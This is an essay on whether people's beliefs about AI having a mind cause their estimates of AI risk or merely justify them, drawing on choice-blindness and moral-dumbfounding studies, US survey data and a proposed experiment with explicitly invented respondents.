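Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed that people can give reasons for a choice that could not have been their real ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), 120 people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of the 354 switched trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers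 also counted suspicions reported afterwards. Some gave a reason that fitted only the wrong face, such as her dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. The researchers call this choice blindness.

People also defend moral opinions they did not give. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 passers-by in a park rated their agreement with 12 statements. A slip of paper then peeled off the questionnaire, reversing two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to want to permit it. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People with stronger opinions corrected the reversals more often, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at either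 end of the scale.

These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, but that doesn't mean they invent their reasons for the choices they did make. Johansson and colleagues say their results warrant no conclusion about the mechanism. A preference between two strangers' faces is also much weaker than the opinion of someone who has argued about AI for years.

### Judgments that outlast their reasons

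In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students. One story they used was about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and suffered no emotional harm. Many ended by saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

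If the reasons had produced the judgment, losing those reasons should have weakened it. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* say that Haidt and Björklund later described another study, in which a distracting task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments. We would expect this if people judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

Although the story is famous, the thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out that direct support came from that single small study. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) challenges the usual interpretation by suggesting that people may not believe such a holiday would leave both siblings unharmed. In that case they still have a reason for their judgment, and the interviewer has only told them to stop using it. Similarly, if someone told Viktor that AI thinks, he might keep his estimate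 because he didn't believe it.

### Mind and worry in surveys

If beliefs about AI minds affect estimates of risk, people who see more mind in AI should tend to be more worried or less worried than others. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report three waves of a survey called AIMS (AI, Morality, and Sentience), each with more than 1,000 US adults. Two of the waves asked the same questions, one in late 2021 and the other in spring 2023:

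| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI thinks analytically (average, 0 to 100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| AI experiences emotions (average, 0 to 100) | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| AI has feelings (average, 0 to 100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| AI may harm future generations (share who agree) | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| AI may harm me personally (share who agree) | 50.7% | 58.7% |

In the second wave, Americans saw more mind in AI on some measures and worried more about it, but the researchers surveyed different people each time, so the table can't show whether the people who saw more mind in AI were the ones who became more worried. ChatGPT came out between the two waves and could have affected both answers. Other measures of mind didn't change significantly, including how far people thought the average robot has consciousness and the average AI has intentions.

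In the third wave, also in 2023, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. That spring, only about 19% of Americans said that any existing AI was sentient. More than a quarter must therefore have thought extinction likely without saying that any existing AI was sentient, though they may have been thinking of future systems when they answered about extinction.

Surveys that compare individuals give mixed results. In Field's survey of experts, views on whether AI might deserve moral concern had little relation to the experts' other beliefs, but those who saw AI as an agent were more likely to see it as dangerous.

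Even a strong correlation between believing that AI has a mind and worrying about extinction wouldn't show which caused the other. If 60 of 100 people who think AI has a mind were worried about extinction, compared with 30 of 100 who think it doesn't, the belief might have caused the worry, the worry might have caused the belief, or something else might have caused both. For example, people who expect AI to become extremely powerful tend to take both its dangers and its possible consciousness seriously, and neither opinion need come from the other. Surveying the same people every year would show which answer changed first, but that wouldn't settle the cause, because a film about a conscious killer robot could change both answers at different speeds.

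### Motives on both sides

Another way to guess whether the belief or the risk estimate came first is to ask who benefits from the belief. Anyone who wants to build, sell or use AI without moral complications has a reason to deny that it could be conscious, and someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may be just as glad to believe that it is. Opinions on both sides therefore look motivated, and some people come close to admitting that theirs are.

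The philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he sometimes rewards a language model for particularly good work by letting it write whatever it wants. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, objected that attributing emotions and motivations to these models "leads us down the path of doomerism and fear over AI". That is a reason to wish the attribution were false, but not evidence that it is false. Krishnan was writing a quick reply, though, and may have had better reasons that he left out.

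Mustafa Suleyman made a longer case in an essay on AI that only seems conscious. He called the debate over whether AI is conscious a distraction, at least for now, and warned that belief in AI consciousness would lead to demands for AI rights and citizenship. He also wrote that there is "zero evidence" of AI consciousness today. Robert Long, who co-wrote a paper that Suleyman cited, replied that it does not make that claim. The paper suggested that the systems of 2023 were not conscious, but also found no obvious technical barriers to building systems that meet its indicators of consciousness.

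Suleyman calls the question of whether AI has a mind a distraction, yet he answers it with complete confidence. That looks suspicious, as though he chose his conclusion in advance, but he may only be overconfident, since people answer carelessly when they think a question is irrelevant to their work. Whatever his motives, he isn't using "it has no mind" to justify feeling safe, because he considers controlling superintelligent AI an enormous challenge.

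Some people who worry about AI risk discuss machine consciousness because they hope that if the public sees AI as similar to humans, they will also see that it could be dangerous for the same reasons humans are. These people accept that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, so discussing consciousness might raise the public's risk estimates for a reason they don't themselves rely on.

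Long's response is to propose studying whether AI systems are conscious. He agrees with Suleyman that seeing consciousness where there is none is risky, but he thinks missing it would be risky too, so neither answer is the cautious default. That is good advice about consciousness, but people's motives are weak evidence of which belief they formed first, because nearly everyone has a motive and someone with one may still have been persuaded by the arguments.

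### An experiment to separate the readings

To find out whether beliefs about AI minds cause risk estimates, researchers would have to change the belief and see whether the estimate follows. They could do it in five steps:

1. Ask participants for their estimate of the risk, how likely they think it is that AI really thinks, and all their reasons for the estimate.
2. Ask which question feels most decisive.
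3. Ask for conditional estimates. (A random half should skip this step, in case stating a number makes people feel they have to stick to it.)
4. Give each participant one of three texts at random: credible evidence that AI thinks, credible evidence that it doesn't, or an article on another subject. All three groups should also read the same description of the AI's capabilities, goals and safeguards.
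5. Repeat the first two steps straight away and again a month later.

The texts won't make anyone certain, so the researchers must calculate how far each estimate should move. Suppose the evidence raises Maya's and Viktor's belief that AI thinks from 10% to 60%. They put the risk at 21% if AI thinks and 1% if it doesn't, so their new estimate should be 0.6 × 21% + 0.4 × 1% = 13%. The table shows invented results for four people. Maya, Viktor and Ingrid said at the start that whether AI thinks was the decisive question, but Ruth did not. Ingrid read the evidence that AI doesn't think, and the others read the evidence that it does.

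| Invented respondent | Belief that AI thinks | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Estimate before | Predicted estimate | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% → 60% | 21% | 1% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| Viktor | 10% → 60% | 21% | 1% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Ingrid | 80% → 20% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Ruth | 10% → 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Maya's belief helped cause her estimate. Viktor and Ingrid expected to change their estimates but didn't, which suggests that they were using the belief to justify them. Ruth didn't change hers either, but she had said that she wouldn't. Her reasons for worry never included AI thinking, so she doesn't need a new reason.

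Viktor may still be honest. Perhaps he realised that people could unplug a thinking machine only when he first considered one carefully. The researchers could check whether he had listed unplugging among his reasons at the start, then show him evidence that a capable machine would be hard to switch off. If his estimate rises, he had found a better reason. If he produces a third reason and stays at 3%, it becomes more likely that he is justifying an estimate he already held.

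A participant could also reject the evidence and still say there is only a 10% chance that AI thinks. His risk estimate should then stay the same, and we couldn't tell from the result whether the belief or the estimate came first. The researchers couldn't just exclude people like him, because those who accept the evidence may differ from them in other ways. They would have to report the results for everyone and say how many people changed their beliefs.

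A second experiment could test the opposite direction, whether feeling safe changes beliefs about AI minds. Half the participants would read that inspectors had found excellent safeguards at AI companies, and half that the safeguards were poor, with no mention of minds. The quality of a company's safeguards is not evidence about whether a machine thinks. If the reassured group still became more confident that machines don't think, the feeling of safety would be producing the belief, just as dislike of the teacher produced the irritation with his accent.

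### The nearest attempts

It is unclear whether any study has recorded people's estimates of AI risk, changed only their beliefs about AI minds, and then recorded the estimates again. Pauketat and colleagues changed what people read about Corion's mind, but they didn't record anyone's estimate of extinction risk before or after. Kestin and Soares recorded estimates before and after a talk, but the talk covered the whole case for AI risk.

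*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on voters. Shortly before the runoff in Argentina's 2015 presidential election, magicians posing as pollsters questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires. They secretly reversed some of the answers, asked people to justify them, and then showed everyone that their opinions fitted the candidate they opposed. People noticed only 40% of the reversals they discussed, yet nobody who had planned to vote for one of the candidates changed their mind. Some said their feelings about the other party were too strong. Others said, in roundabout ways, that the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs, much as Viktor says that thinking was never the point.

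An online version with about 3,100 people gave a similar result. Voting intentions changed for 5% of those whose answers the researchers had altered and 3.9% of those whose answers they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an earlier Swedish experiment using the same kind of trick did shift voting intentions (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Rieznik and colleagues describe Argentine politics at the time as highly polarised, which may be why the trick had little effect on their voters' intentions.

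The Argentine voters were also right not to change their minds, because the score was fake. Participants in the online version felt less confident about the altered answers even when they didn't correct them, so they may have partly noticed something was wrong. A vote also depends on more than someone's answers to a dozen policy questions. An experiment on AI would need to use evidence that deserves to change people's minds, and ask them beforehand how much it should. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether someone who stays at 3% is making excuses, like Viktor, or showing good judgment.
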